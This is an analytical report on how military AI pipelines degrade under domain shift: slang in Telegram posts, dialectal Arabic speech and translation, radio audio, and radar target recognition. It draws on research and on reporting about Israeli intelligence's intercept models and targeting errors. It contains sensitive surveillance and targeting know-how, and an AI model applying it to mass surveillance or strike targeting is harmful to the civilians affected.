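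Each stage may look acceptable when tested separately. Suppose that, on the same set of convoy reports, the recogniser is right on 80%, the translator on 80% and the classifier on 90%, and that an alert requires all three to be right. If the errors are independent, 58% of the reports lead to an alert (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9). If the errors overlap as much as possible, 80% do, and if they never overlap, 50% do. The unit cannot tell from the separate scores which case applies, so it has to test the whole pipeline on real posts.

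One of the Marine officers told reporters that "we still need to validate the sources". That check can catch a false report that the software passes to analysts, but not the convoy post, because no analyst receives it. A unit could find such missed posts by having someone who reads the original language review a random sample of what the software discarded.

### Measuring the distance

Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*, collected early measurements of the problem. A standard program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on was right on 97% of words in the *Wall Street Journal* and 85% of words on Twitter. An entity recogniser with training on news scored 86 on news and 44 on tweets. That score, called F1, combines precision, the share of the program's finds that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that it finds:

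F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Most of Eisenstein's paper is about why people write this way. Inability to spell is a poor explanation, since a study of people who did and did not use such spellings in text messages found no significant difference in their literacy scores. Twitter's 140-character limit is not a much better one, since tweets with "ur" averaged 82 characters and tweets with "your" averaged 85, which left plenty of room for the full word. Nonstandard spelling often shows where writers come from, which group they belong to or how seriously they mean something.

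The obvious fix, rewriting posts in standard language before analysis, can therefore distort or remove information. In Eisenstein's example, the tweet "ya ur website suxx bro", changing "bro" to "brother" suggests that the writer is addressing a relative. In the convoy post, correcting "shchastya" to the standard Russian word for happiness would remove the only mention of the town.

The other repair is to adapt the tools to social media. Eisenstein found that about 64% of the pairs of neighbouring words in a sample of tweets never occurred in a standard collection of newspaper text, but only 28% were missing from a second sample of tweets from the same month. Tools built for tweets should therefore do better on tweets than tools built for news. Eisenstein warned, however, that Twitter contains many kinds of writing, from jokes to royal announcements, and that adapting to the average tweet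 would leave some of them out.

Bashlovkina, Matthews and colleagues (2023), in *SMILE*, measured the distance in tokens. They took four million English posts a month from Twitter and Reddit, and as many ordinary web documents, for April to August 2020. For each collection and month, they built a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and counted how often each token occurred. If a token makes up a share p of the posts and q of the web text, it adds

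(p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

to the total distance. A token that makes up 4% of one collection and 1% of the other adds about 0.04, and a token that is equally common in both adds nothing. By a rule of thumb, a total above 0.25 is a significant difference. The distance between posts and web text was above 2.8 in every month.

In every comparison of two vocabularies, more than 65% of all distinct tokens appeared in only one of them. Two vocabularies of 50,000 tokens each would therefore have at most about 26,000 in common.

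The evidence on how quickly social-media language changes is more mixed. In the SMILE data, the month-to-month distance was above 0.25 for social media and below 0.25 for web text, a roughly twofold difference. Eisenstein found slower drift. When two samples of tweets were a month apart, 24.4% of word pairs were new, and the figure never rose above 25.2%, even for gaps of nearly two years. Samples from different hours of the day differed by about as much. Both measures are averages over all words, so a new nickname for a missile launcher that appears in one post in a hundred thousand may leave them unchanged, even though it could be the word an analyst most needs.

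### Which differences a model can learn

The SMILE benchmark has eleven English tasks, including detecting irony, hate speech and emotions. Bashlovkina and colleagues used it to test what helps a fairly small model, with 220 million parameters, adapt to social-media language. The original model, whose tokeniser and training text came from the web, averaged 62.4 out of 100. A tokeniser built from social-media posts added 1.8 points, training on such posts added 2.8, and the two together added 3.7. The best version, trained on 80% posts and 20% web text, reached 66.6, almost level with a web-trained model fifty times its size. Irony was hard for the original model, which had an F1 of 70, and the new tokeniser alone raised that by about two points.

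These gains do not show which features of informal text the model learned. Srivastava and Chiang tested features separately by altering Wikipedia text in nine controlled ways. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018, because a larger model's original training data might have included similar alterations. They hid one word in each sentence and had BERT fill it in, first without further training and then after training on 264, 2,641 or 26,415 altered sentences. The table gives the percentage of hidden tokens BERT filled in correctly for six of the nine alterations and for unaltered text.

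| Change to the text | Example | No further training | 264 sentences | 2,641 sentences | 26,415 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | boots | 58.8 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 47.7 |
| Similar consonants swapped | boots → poodz | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Each letter moved one place in the alphabet | boots → cpput | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Words split into single letters | boots → b, o, o, t, s | 5.4 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
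| Prefixes and suffixes exchanged | nonsense → absense | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
| Words replaced by a narrower term | boot → buskin | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| Words replaced by their opposite | good → bad | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

The last tenfold increase in data added 3.5 points for swapped consonants and less than one for shifted letters, compared with 10 for opposites and 20 for narrower terms. Srivastava and Chiang conclude that more examples can teach a model new words and senses but help little with unusual spelling, because the model works on whole tokens and has no direct access to the letters inside them. The figures come from single runs, so small differences are unreliable.

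For an army, this result is fairly encouraging for words like "korobochka" and less so for words like "shchas". But the experiment altered every training sentence. Real slang appears much less often, and a unit might collect only a few dozen posts containing a given term before people stop using it.

Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, found a similar split between kinds of variation and tried a separate repair for each. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The smaller of two specialised models, with 14 million parameters, was right on 89.1% of nearly 10,000 standard sentence pairs. Common slang such as "gonna" and "pic" lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. Replacing words with emoji lowered it by 8 points, and adding a filler such as "no cap" or "deadass" lowered it by 9. All three changes together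 reduced it to 75.9%.

The emoji were missing from the smaller model's list of tokens, so its tokeniser replaced every one of them with the same marker for unknown text. A tank emoji and a heart would be identical to that model. Turning emoji back into words before the tokeniser ran repaired most of the damage. Extra training helped less, because the tokeniser had already removed the information. The tokeniser preserved the fillers, but the model treated them as part of the message. For example, it labelled "boys play football deadass" as contradicting a sentence about two boys playing football. Training on sentences with fillers fixed this. With both repairs, accuracy on the fully altered pairs recovered to 88.9%, above the 81.6% of GPT-4o-mini, a much larger general model without special training.

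That comparison favors the small model, since Aluguvelly trained it on the same kinds of change that appeared in the test. A list of known fillers does not help with new ones that appear later. On a second, more varied set of sentences, GPT-4o-mini lost only one point when all the changes were present.

### Large and small models in 2026

Large models now read most informal text well, and their remaining errors mostly occur in posts that combine slang with missing context. *CULTURE-CMT* (November 2026) is the most recent test. Wu and colleagues started with 40,000 Chinese social-media comments and kept 572 that were hard to translate into English because they used slang, depended on the surrounding discussion, or both. They then counted how often a translation failed to convey the comment's meaning, feeling or purpose.

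When given the original discussion, and each in its better setting, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed on 19.8% of comments, GPT-5.6 Terra on 20.5% and Claude Opus 5 on 22.9%. The comments were chosen for their difficulty, so these rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary posts, and newer flagship models may do better. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026), which tested more than 20 models, also reported that even large ones may struggle with slang, new words and tone.

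Model size mattered less than one might expect. A model with 27 billion parameters had the lowest failure rate, 17.7%, after Wu and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million other social-media examples. Its rate before that training was 23.1%. A model with nine billion parameters had a rate of 29.7%. With 572 comments, a rate near 20% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so the leading models are nearly tied. The exact rates are even less certain because another AI model scored the translations, and in a separate check it agreed with human judges on 77% of translations.

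Supplying the discussion cut GPT-5.6 Terra's failure rate from 29.2% to 20.5% but made no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A pipeline that stores each post without its thread therefore discards useful evidence. Comments that both used slang and needed context remained the hardest. The specially trained model failed on 26.7% of this group, which would include the convoy post, compared with 15.9% of comments that only used slang and 12.3% of those that only needed context.

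Carpenter and colleagues tested four somewhat older large models on picking out the few relevant posts, the step that matters most for alerting. GPT-5 marked 30 of the "smack" tweets as about opioids. A human annotator had marked 28, including 25 of GPT-5's 30, and had been unsure about the other five. All four models also disagreed with the annotator about a tweet that mentioned "actavis". The researchers checked and decided that the models were probably right, because Actavis had made a codeine cough syrup.

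To imitate slang that could not have been in any model's training data, the researchers replaced the drug words in 160 tweets, half of them about opioids, with the names of Pokémon characters. On average, 98% of the tweets the models flagged were relevant, but they flagged only 59% of the relevant ones. Relevant posts would be rarer in a real stream, so most alerts would be false, as with the tanks on the supply road. If one post in 200 were relevant, only about one alert in five would be correct at the same error rates. Even so, a few correct alerts may be enough for an analyst to notice a new term and search for it, which is how Carpenter and colleagues suggest using the models.

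A ship with a poor data link, or an army without frontier models on its classified networks, needs a model that fits on its own computers. In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) tested seven such models, each with at most eight billion parameters, on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. They collected 313 Australian and 64 Indian slang phrases, such as "far out" for surprise and "prepone" for moving a meeting earlier, and removed each phrase from example sentences.

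The models supplied the missing phrase correctly about 2% of the time, or 4% with a hint that the answer was regional slang. When they chose from four options, they were right 49% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They did better on Indian phrases (54%) than on Australian ones (44%). The multiple-choice score, though still poor, is more relevant to an analyst. The first task is stricter than an analyst needs, since a model can understand a sentence and still put "wow" where the writer had "far out", and many of the errors were of this sort.

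Small models interpret slang much better when they are given its definition. Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026), in *From Utterances to Networks*, used 1,333 Reddit comments from communities whose moderators keep glossaries. The small open model Gemma-4-E4B judged whether a term had its slang meaning with an F1 of 93 when given the comment, the term and its definition. Its F1 was 84 when it had to check the comment against the whole glossary. For Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, F1 fell from 87 to 63. The researchers attribute these drops more to the longer input than to the slang. Software on a closed network could therefore search each post for glossary terms and give the model only the matching definitions, as Wang and colleagues did in their own analysis. Their method processed 10,000 comments in about four minutes on one powerful processor. People would still have to notice terms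 such as "korobochka" and write the definitions.

Replacing the oldest components may help more than any of this. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared tools that find names and other personal details in text. On text with typos, a Qwen language model had an F1 of 87, while spaCy, the toolkit behind the war-news project's entity recogniser, had 52.

Where real posts are scarce, engineers may use a large model to write artificial ones for training. In *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, Wu and Sun (2025) compared slang from GPT-4o and Llama 3 with entries in a slang dictionary. People's slang was split fairly evenly between new words and existing words given new meanings, while the models mostly invented words. The models' slang was also more cheerful and contained less sex and swearing. Artificial posts like these would contain too few ordinary words with hidden meanings, which are harder for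 an alerting system to detect than invented words.

### Telegram posts from the war in Ukraine

Much of the relevant text from the war in Ukraine appears on Telegram, a messaging service with large public channels. *Hidden Persuasion* (2025) reports that Telegram was the main source of information for 44% of Ukrainians after the 2022 invasion. Bashlovkina and colleagues assembled training data of six billion English posts from Twitter, Reddit, Facebook and Telegram, but only 0.1% came from Telegram, too little for them to train a separate model on it.

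*Hidden Persuasion* is one of the closer civilian tests to military use. It trained fairly small models, including Google's Gemma 2, to detect manipulation in Telegram posts, mainly in Ukrainian and Russian, and to mark the manipulative words. The models had only the text, not the account's history or readers' reactions. A post could contain several manipulation techniques, and some techniques were much rarer than others.

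Doing well at this task does not show that a system can report convoys accurately. A manipulative post may be easy to recognise by its tone, but a convoy report depends on the place, number, time and type of vehicle, and one error can make it useless or dangerous. A direct test would require real posts, in their threads, matched with independently confirmed movements. Armed forces could assemble this collection more easily than civilian researchers because they hold drone and satellite records that could confirm what was on the road.

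## Spoken dialect, radio speech and intercepted calls

Software usually has to transcribe a phone call before it can translate or search it. Speech recognisers learn from transcribed recordings, many of them of clear speech in the standard form of a major language. But people on the phone often speak in dialect, over poor lines, and leave out what the other person already knows. Arabic shows the consequences well because researchers have tested recognisers on many of its dialects and journalists have reported how one army uses such software in war.

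### Written and spoken Arabic

Arabic has more than 400 million speakers, most of whom write one form of the language and speak another. Newspapers, official documents and most of the Arabic text available for training models use Modern Standard Arabic. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) notes that most everyday conversation takes place in regional dialects, which have their own sounds, words and grammar and vary even within a country.

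For *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had people translate 3,135 English exam questions into five dialects, for comparison with a standard Arabic version. In the answer option "only for women", the word for women is "nisa" in standard Arabic, "sittat" in Egyptian, "harim" in Saudi, "niswan" in Syrian and "ayalat" in Moroccan. Of all the distinct words in the standard and Saudi versions, 70% appeared in both, compared with 51% for standard and Syrian and 41% for standard and Moroccan. These distances depend on the subject. An earlier study of travel phrases placed Saudi much further from standard Arabic. The results probably differ because exam questions contain many technical terms that the dialects share.

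Most of this is covariate shift, since the sounds and words change but their correct meaning does not. Some of it is concept shift, where the same word has a different meaning. For example, a Palestinian who says "ya'tik al-afya" is wishing someone good health, but in Morocco "afya" means fire. Dialects also have no standard spelling, so two careful transcribers can write the same spoken sentence differently.

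### From sound to search result

*Sada-ASR* (2026) breaks down the errors of a new Arabic speech recogniser of the same name. For every 100 words of Lebanese speech, the recogniser replaced 16.7 words with wrong ones, left out 7.1 and added 1.2, which gives a word error rate of 25%. The rate can exceed 100% if a recogniser adds enough words that nobody spoke.

Some transcription errors matter more than others. Sada-ASR tends to write the Lebanese word for "a lot", roughly "kteer", with the consonants of the standard form, "katheer". This counts as a full word error, although any Arabic reader would understand it, and an exact search for the dialect spelling would miss it. Other errors look small but change the meaning. In *Almieyar* (2026), a test in which dialect speakers described pictures aloud, many errors involved weak letters and short grammatical parts of words. In Cairo Arabic, a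 single consonant at the start of a verb marks the future, so a recogniser that drops it could make a statement about what someone plans to do read as one about what they usually do.

In an invented example, a recogniser gets each word right 75% of the time, and an analyst searches for a two-word name. If the errors are independent, the name comes out intact in 56% of mentions (0.75 × 0.75). If a translator then renders 90% of the intact names correctly, the analyst can find 51% of mentions in the translated text. If errors are also independent between mentions, a name that comes up three times in a call has an 88% chance of appearing correctly at least once. But a recogniser that gets a name wrong once will often make the same error when the same speaker repeats it. In the worst case, three mentions give the same 51% chance as one.

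*VākQA* (2026) measured this build-up on spoken questions in Telugu, an Indian language. The researchers gave a question-answering model either the correct text of each question or a recogniser's transcript. With the transcript, 11.9% of the answers got worse and 4.8% got better. In one case, the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounded similar, and the model's answer changed from "fungus", which was correct, to "heat". Machine translation also made answers worse. They scored 3.63 on average with the correct Telugu text, 2.74 when the researchers translated that text, and between 2.44 and 2.80 when they translated a recogniser's transcript.

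Machine translators make errors even when the source text is perfect. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) had people check translations from English into dialects. In one, a model translated "around here" using the Arabic word for "around" that means "approximately", which turned a location into a quantity. Such errors are harder to fix through training because paired texts are scarce. To compensate, teams in *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026), the first shared competition on translating dialectal Arabic, built their own training pairs or searched for similar examples.

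Altakrori and colleagues used Google's translator to convert dialect questions into standard Arabic, which most tools handle better, by way of English. Translating the questions into English raised the average accuracy of 19 models by 5.6 points, though much of the gain came from two models that were poor at Arabic. Translating that English into standard Arabic reduced the gain to 0.3 points. The researchers suspect that errors in the first translation caused more errors in the second.

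Converting dialect to standard language can work when the speech recogniser does it well. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) tested programs that sort German dialect requests by topic and purpose. The programs did better with transcripts from the best recognisers than with written dialect, apparently because the recognisers had moved the speech closer to standard German.

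Another option is a model that works directly from sound, without a transcript. *PolySpeech-100* (Yang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a Cantonese example in which a recogniser transcribed the word for Eskimos as meaningless characters that sound similar. The language model that read the transcript chose "Norwegians", while a model that worked from the sound answered correctly. On Chinese dialects, the best open direct models beat the pipelines that pair a recogniser with a language model. On Arabic dialects, however, the best pipeline averaged 62% and the best open direct model 52%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of Arabic speech in the direct models' training data.

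### Unit 8200's language model

Unit 8200 is a cyber and surveillance unit of Israeli military intelligence. Most of what outsiders know about its work on dialect comes from +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the news site Local Call and the *Guardian*. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the unit was building a large language model and training it on intercepted conversations between Palestinians.

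Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, described it on the record in a lecture in Tel Aviv. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the army had set up a team to explore the technology. According to Sayedoff, the existing models could process only standard Arabic, so military intelligence needed its own, based "on the dialects that hate us". He also said the team had tried to collect all the Arabic data Israel had ever had.

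An anonymous source put the training set at 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Another said there is hardly enough spoken Arabic online to train such a model. Ordinary calls are therefore useful for training even when they have no intelligence value, because they show how people talk. An example is someone phoning a friend to say that they are waiting outside the school.

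This is a sensible way to deal with domain shift, because the unit collected data from the domain where it meant to use the model, which most developers of military AI cannot do. Sayedoff's remark is weaker evidence of how badly the earlier models performed, because he was explaining why his project was needed and the investigation quotes no error rates from him. When the article appeared, it was unclear whether the army had begun to use the model, or how it would. It is also not public who or what transcribed the calls. If a speech recogniser did, the model may have learned its mistakes as if they were Arabic.

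The unit was already using smaller language models to transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search it for keywords. Commanders in the West Bank could therefore read intercepted material without knowing Arabic or asking the unit's language centres. One source described a model that picks out Palestinians whose words indicate "troublemaking".

The main objection to the project concerns the source of its data. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was training the model on the private information of people it had no reason to suspect, and that the model might then be used to mark people as suspects. Nadim Nashif, director of the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh, called it a "grave and continuous violation of Palestinian digital rights". Improving accuracy would not resolve this objection and might strengthen it, since private conversations are the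 most useful data for closing the dialect gap. Israeli intelligence sources said the most pressing issue in the West Bank was the number of arrests the models made possible, more than the models' accuracy.

The army did not answer the journalists' specific questions, citing their sensitivity. It said professionals lead a "rigorous process" for any use of technological tools to ensure "maximum accuracy of the intelligence information".

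### Translation errors and targeting

On 19 February 2025, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in a separate Associated Press (AP) investigation, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, that an Israeli intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew.

According to an officer who works with the systems, the army uses Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to compile phone calls, texts and audio messages, which it transcribes and translates. Analysts can then search large amounts of text for terms and patterns. For example, they can find people giving each other directions and compare the result with the army's own AI systems to work out a location. An error like the one with "around here" could matter a great deal in that use. A person's profile lists the time and participants of each intercepted call, but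 an analyst has to take an extra step to hear the original audio or see a translated transcript.

The army told AP that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any phone conversation translated from Arabic and any intelligence used to identify a target. This check works only if the reviewer notices the error. The army also said its AI tools produce targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had often helped to minimise civilian casualties.

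The Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, a longer version of the investigation, describes two specific cases, neither known to involve translation. In the first, an officer said the system had misidentified a list of high-school students as potential militants. He gave this as an example of wrong data attached to people's profiles.

The second is an air strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023. It hit a car in which Hoda Hijazi was fleeing with her mother and three daughters, aged 10, 12 and 14. Hijazi survived and the others died. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, that other intelligence could have placed a person there, and that the error could have happened at any point. A second source confirmed that the strike was a mistake. The army denied using AI during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped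 select the target.

The translation finding therefore rests on one anonymous officer with direct experience. It is not known how many mistakes he saw, whether anyone died as a result, which translator produced the errors or whether an Arabic speaker had reviewed them. It is also unclear whether dialect was the cause. The translator may have mistranslated a standard word, or received a faulty transcript, possibly containing words that nobody said. OpenAI has acknowledged that its speech recogniser Whisper, which handles Arabic, sometimes produces such text, including violent rhetoric. Company records that AP reviewed show heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models, but do not identify which ones.

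The army could find out by repeating the Telugu experiment on its own material. If a mistranslation disappears when a person supplies the correct transcript, the recogniser caused it; otherwise the translator did. To test whether dialect was the reason, the army could ask a speaker of the same dialect to reword the sentence in standard Arabic, then run that version through the translator.

### The cost of dialect in written tests

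Public tests show how much dialect tends to affect accuracy, though they cannot establish what happened in Israel. Altakrori and colleagues tested 19 small open models, with at most 13 billion parameters. On average, the models answered 62.8% of the questions correctly in English, 51.9% in standard Arabic and 47.7% in dialect, against 25% for guessing. Moroccan was the hardest dialect, at 45.0%. Every model did worse in dialect than in standard Arabic, but the average drop of about four points is well short of the failure that Sayedoff described, and less than half the drop from English to standard Arabic. The translators kept standard words where these sounded natural, so casual speech is probably harder than these questions.

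The same models identified the dialect of a text correctly 18% of the time, when guessing among the six options would give 17%. Telling them the dialect lowered their accuracy on the exam questions by about two points. An army that wants to send each text to a model for the right dialect would need a separate tool to identify the dialect, and the best such tool in the study was right about half the time.

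*Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues, November 2026) reports a broader comparison, using Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The researchers used four collections in which every item exists in both standard Arabic and dialect, so differences in content could not explain differences in accuracy. Jev's accuracy in sorting texts by topic was 0.35 percentage points lower in dialect, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Its accuracy fell by 3.6 points on knowledge questions, 5.7 on reading comprehension and 7.9 on working out what Palestinian bank customers wanted.

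Elsafty and colleagues do not claim to know why the gaps differ. One plausible reason is that a few words, such as "vaccine" or "goal", are enough to identify a topic, whereas a customer's request can depend on a verb or a small grammatical word. If so, software that sorts intercepted calls by subject could work well in dialect while software that infers a caller's intentions works much worse. The loss also depends on the model, as Gemma-4-31B, an open model, lost only 4.4 points on the banking requests. The averages also combine dialects with different losses. On reading comprehension, Jev lost 2.8 points in Egyptian Arabic and 8.6 in Iraqi Arabic.

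A small gap between a model's scores in standard Arabic and in dialect can be misleading, so a buyer needs to see both scores. Jais-2-8B, a model built for Arabic, lost just 3.8 points on the banking requests in dialect, but it got only 20% of them right in standard Arabic. Jev's gap on the knowledge questions shrank by about one point between two versions because the newer version did worse in standard Arabic, while its accuracy in dialect stayed at 81.1%.

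On some written tests, the largest models now do about as well in Arabic dialect as in standard Arabic. Al Kautsar and colleagues wrote short conversations about daily life in 13 Arab countries, in standard Arabic and in each country's dialect, and asked models to choose the culturally appropriate reply from three options. GPT-5 was right on 94.3% in standard Arabic and 94.8% in dialect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 94.2% and 93.9%. SILMA, an Arabic model with nine billion parameters, was right on 78.3% in standard Arabic but only 71.6% in dialect. A unit that must keep its software off outside networks may be limited to smaller models like SILMA.

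Good results for a country's best-known dialect may not extend to its other dialects. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) compared Cairo Arabic with Sa'idi, the second most spoken dialect in Egypt. They took Sa'idi sentences and, in most cases, changed one feature to its Cairo equivalent. Four of the five models tested rated the Cairo version the most probable about 80% of the time, even though the rest of the sentence was Sa'idi. The models also tended to answer exam questions less accurately when these contained Sa'idi features, though this varied between models.

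### Dialect in recorded speech

The differences are much larger in speech. Yang and colleagues gave 22 systems a passage, a question and four possible answers, all as audio. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the systems. Guessing would score 25% on average. The third system is a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the speech and the language model Qwen2.5 answers the question.

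| Variety of Arabic | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-Audio-mini | Whisper with Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard | 94 | 88 | 75 |
| Najdi (central Saudi Arabia) | 98 | 82 | 75 |
| Mesopotamian (Iraq) | 98 | 69 | 57 |
| Egyptian | 94 | 72 | 71 |
| North Levantine (Syria and Lebanon) | 78 | 48 | 56 |
| Moroccan | 70 | 34 | 52 |

GPT-Audio-mini was nearly as good as Gemini on standard Arabic but not far above guessing on Moroccan, so testing it only on standard Arabic would have missed this weakness. Gemini did better on two dialects than on standard Arabic, so its overall Arabic ability is no longer the obstacle that Sayedoff described, but it still lost 24 points on Moroccan. Both models would probably score lower on intercepted calls, because the dialect recordings are synthesised speech with no interruptions, mumbling or background noise.

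Recognisers make more errors on human speech than the best scores in the table might suggest. *Arab Voices* (2026) tested 14 recognisers on recordings from several countries. Word error rates ranged from 11% to 34% on Syrian speech, from 46% to 83% on Palestinian, and from 80% to well over 100% on Moroccan. The best rate for Levantine Arabic as a whole was 24%, so a buyer who saw only that figure would underestimate the errors on Palestinian speech, where the best rate was almost twice as high. Unit 8200's own recognisers may do much better on Palestinian calls if the unit trained them on such calls.

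Dialect is only part of the explanation, however. *Arab Voices* also includes a separate set of Damascus speech, on which all 14 recognisers had error rates between 48% and 56%. The lowest error rate on the other Syrian recordings was 11%. Both sets are Syrian Arabic, so the recordings, the speakers or the spelling in the reference transcripts must account for much of the difference. The Palestinian figure may also partly reflect these factors.

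More recent results also vary with the test. In *Almieyar*, from September 2026, the best of 12 systems had an error rate of 33.6% on Levantine speech, and the next best had 45.3%. Error rates on two dialects of the same North African family could differ by 16.8 points. In November, *Sada-ASR* reported error rates of about 20% on Syrian and 23% to 25% on Lebanese for the two recognisers it compared in detail. At those rates, an analyst can usually tell what a call is about but cannot rely on any particular word.

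### Speech over the radio

Armies do not publish error rates for intercepted radio traffic. The closest public evidence comes from air-traffic control and police radio, where people also talk quickly over noisy channels and use call signs and jargon.

Researchers at the Republic of Singapore Air Force tested Whisper on air-traffic radio in Southeast Asian-accented English. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong et al., 2025) reports a word error rate of 93% for one of its largest versions without further training. The researchers then trained a much smaller version on recordings from an internal collection and got an error rate of 9.8% on held-out recordings from that collection. The smaller model needs only about two gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on modest equipment in the field. They suggest using such tools to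 monitor several radio channels at once and to rely less on scarce language experts.

The improvement was largely local. On two other collections of air-traffic speech, with different accents and place names, the same small model had error rates of 51% and 57%. Both rates were above 90% before the extra training, but they were still too high for an operator to trust the model. An air force that bought it because of its 9.8% error rate and used it in another region could get five times as many errors.

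Police radio shows how much of the difficulty lies in the sound itself. Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, collected about 62,000 transmissions from Chicago. Recognisers without special training had error rates of around 50%, including an earlier version of Whisper that had an error rate of 2.7% on audiobook recordings. After training on 33 hours of the police recordings, the best recogniser reached 27%. It did almost as well, at 30% to 31%, in two parts of the city missing from its training data.

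People also found the recordings hard to transcribe. When two people transcribed the same audio, their versions typically differed by 26% to 29%, and about 13% of the transmissions contained speech that a transcriber marked as unintelligible. The trained recogniser was therefore close to human level, although the comparison is rough because the people heard long stretches of audio while the recogniser processed one transmission at a time. The disagreements and unintelligible speech also mean that some messages have no known correct transcript to use for training or testing.

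*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) simulated the digital radios that emergency services use and introduced transmission errors. Human listeners did better than every speech recogniser configuration tested, most clearly when errors came in long bursts.

Noise and faster speech can also lower accuracy more on dialects than on major languages. When Yang and colleagues added loud hiss to their recordings, the accuracy of Fun-Audio-Chat, an open model, fell from 92% to 80% in English and from 80% to 62% in the Chinese dialect of Sichuan. Playing the speech 20% faster lowered the model's accuracy by 2.6 points on major languages and 8.8 points on Chinese dialects. But noise lowered the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, about as much on major languages as on Chinese dialects.

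Radio transmission can cause errors before transcription starts, because a system that monitors many channels must first identify the language to pass the speech to the right recogniser. Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Domain Shift in Spoken Language Identification*, tested this step at the defence company Thales and AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency. A leading model that covers 126 languages correctly identified the language in 96% of clean recordings, 79% of recordings with other voices in the background, and 71% of recordings passed through LPC10, a codec that heavily compresses speech for low-bandwidth links.

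Training on LPC10 speech raised the model's accuracy on that speech to 92% but lowered its accuracy on recordings with background voices by 11 points, to 68%. Training on several other kinds of distortion left accuracy on LPC10 speech at about 69%. A unit that listens to several types of radio therefore needs training recordings from each type, which it will not always have when an opponent changes equipment.

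## Target recognition in new terrain, weather and viewing angles

An image recogniser's accuracy depends on the camera or radar as much as a speech recogniser's depends on the radio. It also depends on the terrain, the weather, and the sensor's height and viewing direction, few of which an army can choose in wartime.

### What a recogniser takes in

A recogniser receives an image as a grid of numbers. In a photograph the numbers record light, and in a thermal image they show roughly how warm each surface is. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Metal corners on a vehicle return strong echoes and appear bright. The vehicle blocks pulses from reaching the ground just behind it, leaving a dark area called the radar shadow.

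*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic radar system as having three steps. The system first discards areas that obviously contain no vehicle, then separates real vehicles from natural clutter, and finally names the vehicle type. Many published accuracy figures cover only the last step. Researchers give the software a small image that already contains one vehicle, so the score doesn't account for vehicles the earlier steps would have missed.

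New terrain, weather and viewing angles mostly cause covariate shifts, because the image can change a great deal while the vehicle stays the same. Snow or jungle changes most of the pixels around it. If a camera flies twice as high, a vehicle that was 70 pixels long appears 35 pixels long and covers a quarter of the area. A tank shows its wheels and gun from the side, but mainly its roof from above. A tree may cover the turret, which distinguishes a tank from other tracked vehicles.

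Viewing angle matters even more in radar. The depression angle is how steeply the beam points down, from 0° for horizontal to 90° for straight down. On flat ground, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a radar shadow of 2.5 ÷ tan(angle) metres, which is 9.3 metres at 15° and 1.4 metres at 60°. The pulse also reaches the roof earlier than it would reach the ground below, so the roof appears too close to the radar. This displacement, called layover, is 2.5 × tan(angle) metres, or 0.7 metres at 15° and 4.3 metres at 60°. An ordinary change of flight path can change the angle substantially. For a radar 3,000 metres up, the angle is 30° when the vehicle is 5.2 kilometres away along the ground and 60° when it is 1.7 kilometres away.

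### Radar images with the vehicle removed

In the late 1990s, two US defence research agencies released MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten vehicle types. Researchers have tested radar recognisers on it ever since. In the standard test, they train a network on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. Modern networks are right about 99% of the time on this test.

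*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much of that score the background alone can produce. The study trained three copies of the same kind of network, one on complete images, one on images with the square containing the vehicle blacked out, and one on images with everything outside that square blacked out. It tested each copy on images masked the same way as its training images. It repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

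| Test images | Complete image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10.0 |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
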